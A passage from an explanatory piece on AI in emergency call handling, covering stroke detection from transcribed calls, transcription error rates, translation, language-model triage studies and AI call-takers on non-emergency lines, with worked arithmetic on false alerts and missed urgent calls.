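Newer speech and language models can process calls in more ways than the Copenhagen software could. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian system that transcribes calls with a version of OpenAI's Whisper, then combines an analysis of the words with the patient's medical history to estimate the chance of a stroke. On 2,980 recorded calls, the system had a sensitivity of 81.0 per cent and a specificity of 79.6 per cent, which means it wrongly flagged about one in five of the calls that did not involve a stroke. It identified nine of 14 strokes that call-takers had missed.

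Strokes made up 23 per cent of that sample, so about 54 per cent of the system's positive results were right. The study's figures suggest that, in the real centre, roughly 74 in every 10,000 calls concern a stroke. For every 10,000 calls, the system would raise about 60 true alerts and 2,025 false ones, so only 3 per cent of its alerts would be right. The researchers have not yet adjusted the threshold and describe their evaluation as exploratory. The system will have to raise far fewer false alerts before call-takers could use it.

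Transcription can fail before any analysis begins. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or added words as a percentage of the words spoken. Lee and colleagues report a rate of 35.8 per cent for Whisper on simulated French emergency calls, while another model reached 16.1 per cent, or roughly one error for every six words, after training on similar calls. A wrong street type may do little harm, but dropping the "not" from "he's not breathing" reverses the most important fact in the call.

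Translation could help with the language barriers that caused missed arrests in Copenhagen. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, examine a text-to-911 service that advertises 55 languages and identify common misconceptions about such technology. The number of languages does not show how accurately the service translates a description of chest pain in each one. A centre would need to test its accuracy with fluent speakers before relying on the service.

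Tests of language models as triage assistants have mostly used invented cases. In one study that Lee and colleagues describe, GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics 76.5 per cent of the time about which request should get an ambulance first. Agreement rose to 93.8 per cent when the paramedics were unanimous, so the model did worse on the harder choices, where a dispatcher would most want advice. In *DispatchMAS* (2026), language models played both caller and dispatcher, and four physicians assessed 100 of the conversations. These simulations may be useful for training, but they can't show how a call-taker would respond to advice with a distressed caller on the line.

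### Software that answers the call itself

Some American centres now let AI answer callers directly, mainly on non-emergency lines. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42 per cent of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed wanted it to start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. A regional centre in Massachusetts is phasing in a multilingual system for non-emergency calls, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). New Orleans uses AI on its emergency line to screen some duplicate reports of car crashes when no human call-taker is free, as TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* explains.

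This gives software much more initiative than it had in Copenhagen, where a person was already talking to the caller and could ignore a bad alert. On an automated line, the software has to recognise that a call is urgent and hand it to a person, who may not know about the call until then.

In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call-taker handled more than 35,000 calls within months during a severe staff shortage, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. That must have freed much staff time, but the total does not show how many urgent calls the software failed to pass on. If one call in 200 was urgent and the software recognised 95 per cent of those, it would have missed about nine of 175 urgent calls.

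A random sample of 1,000 recordings would probably not reveal the problem, since it would contain only 0.25 missed calls on average. The centre would do better to look up which callers rang 911 soon afterwards or needed an ambulance that day, then listen to their first calls.
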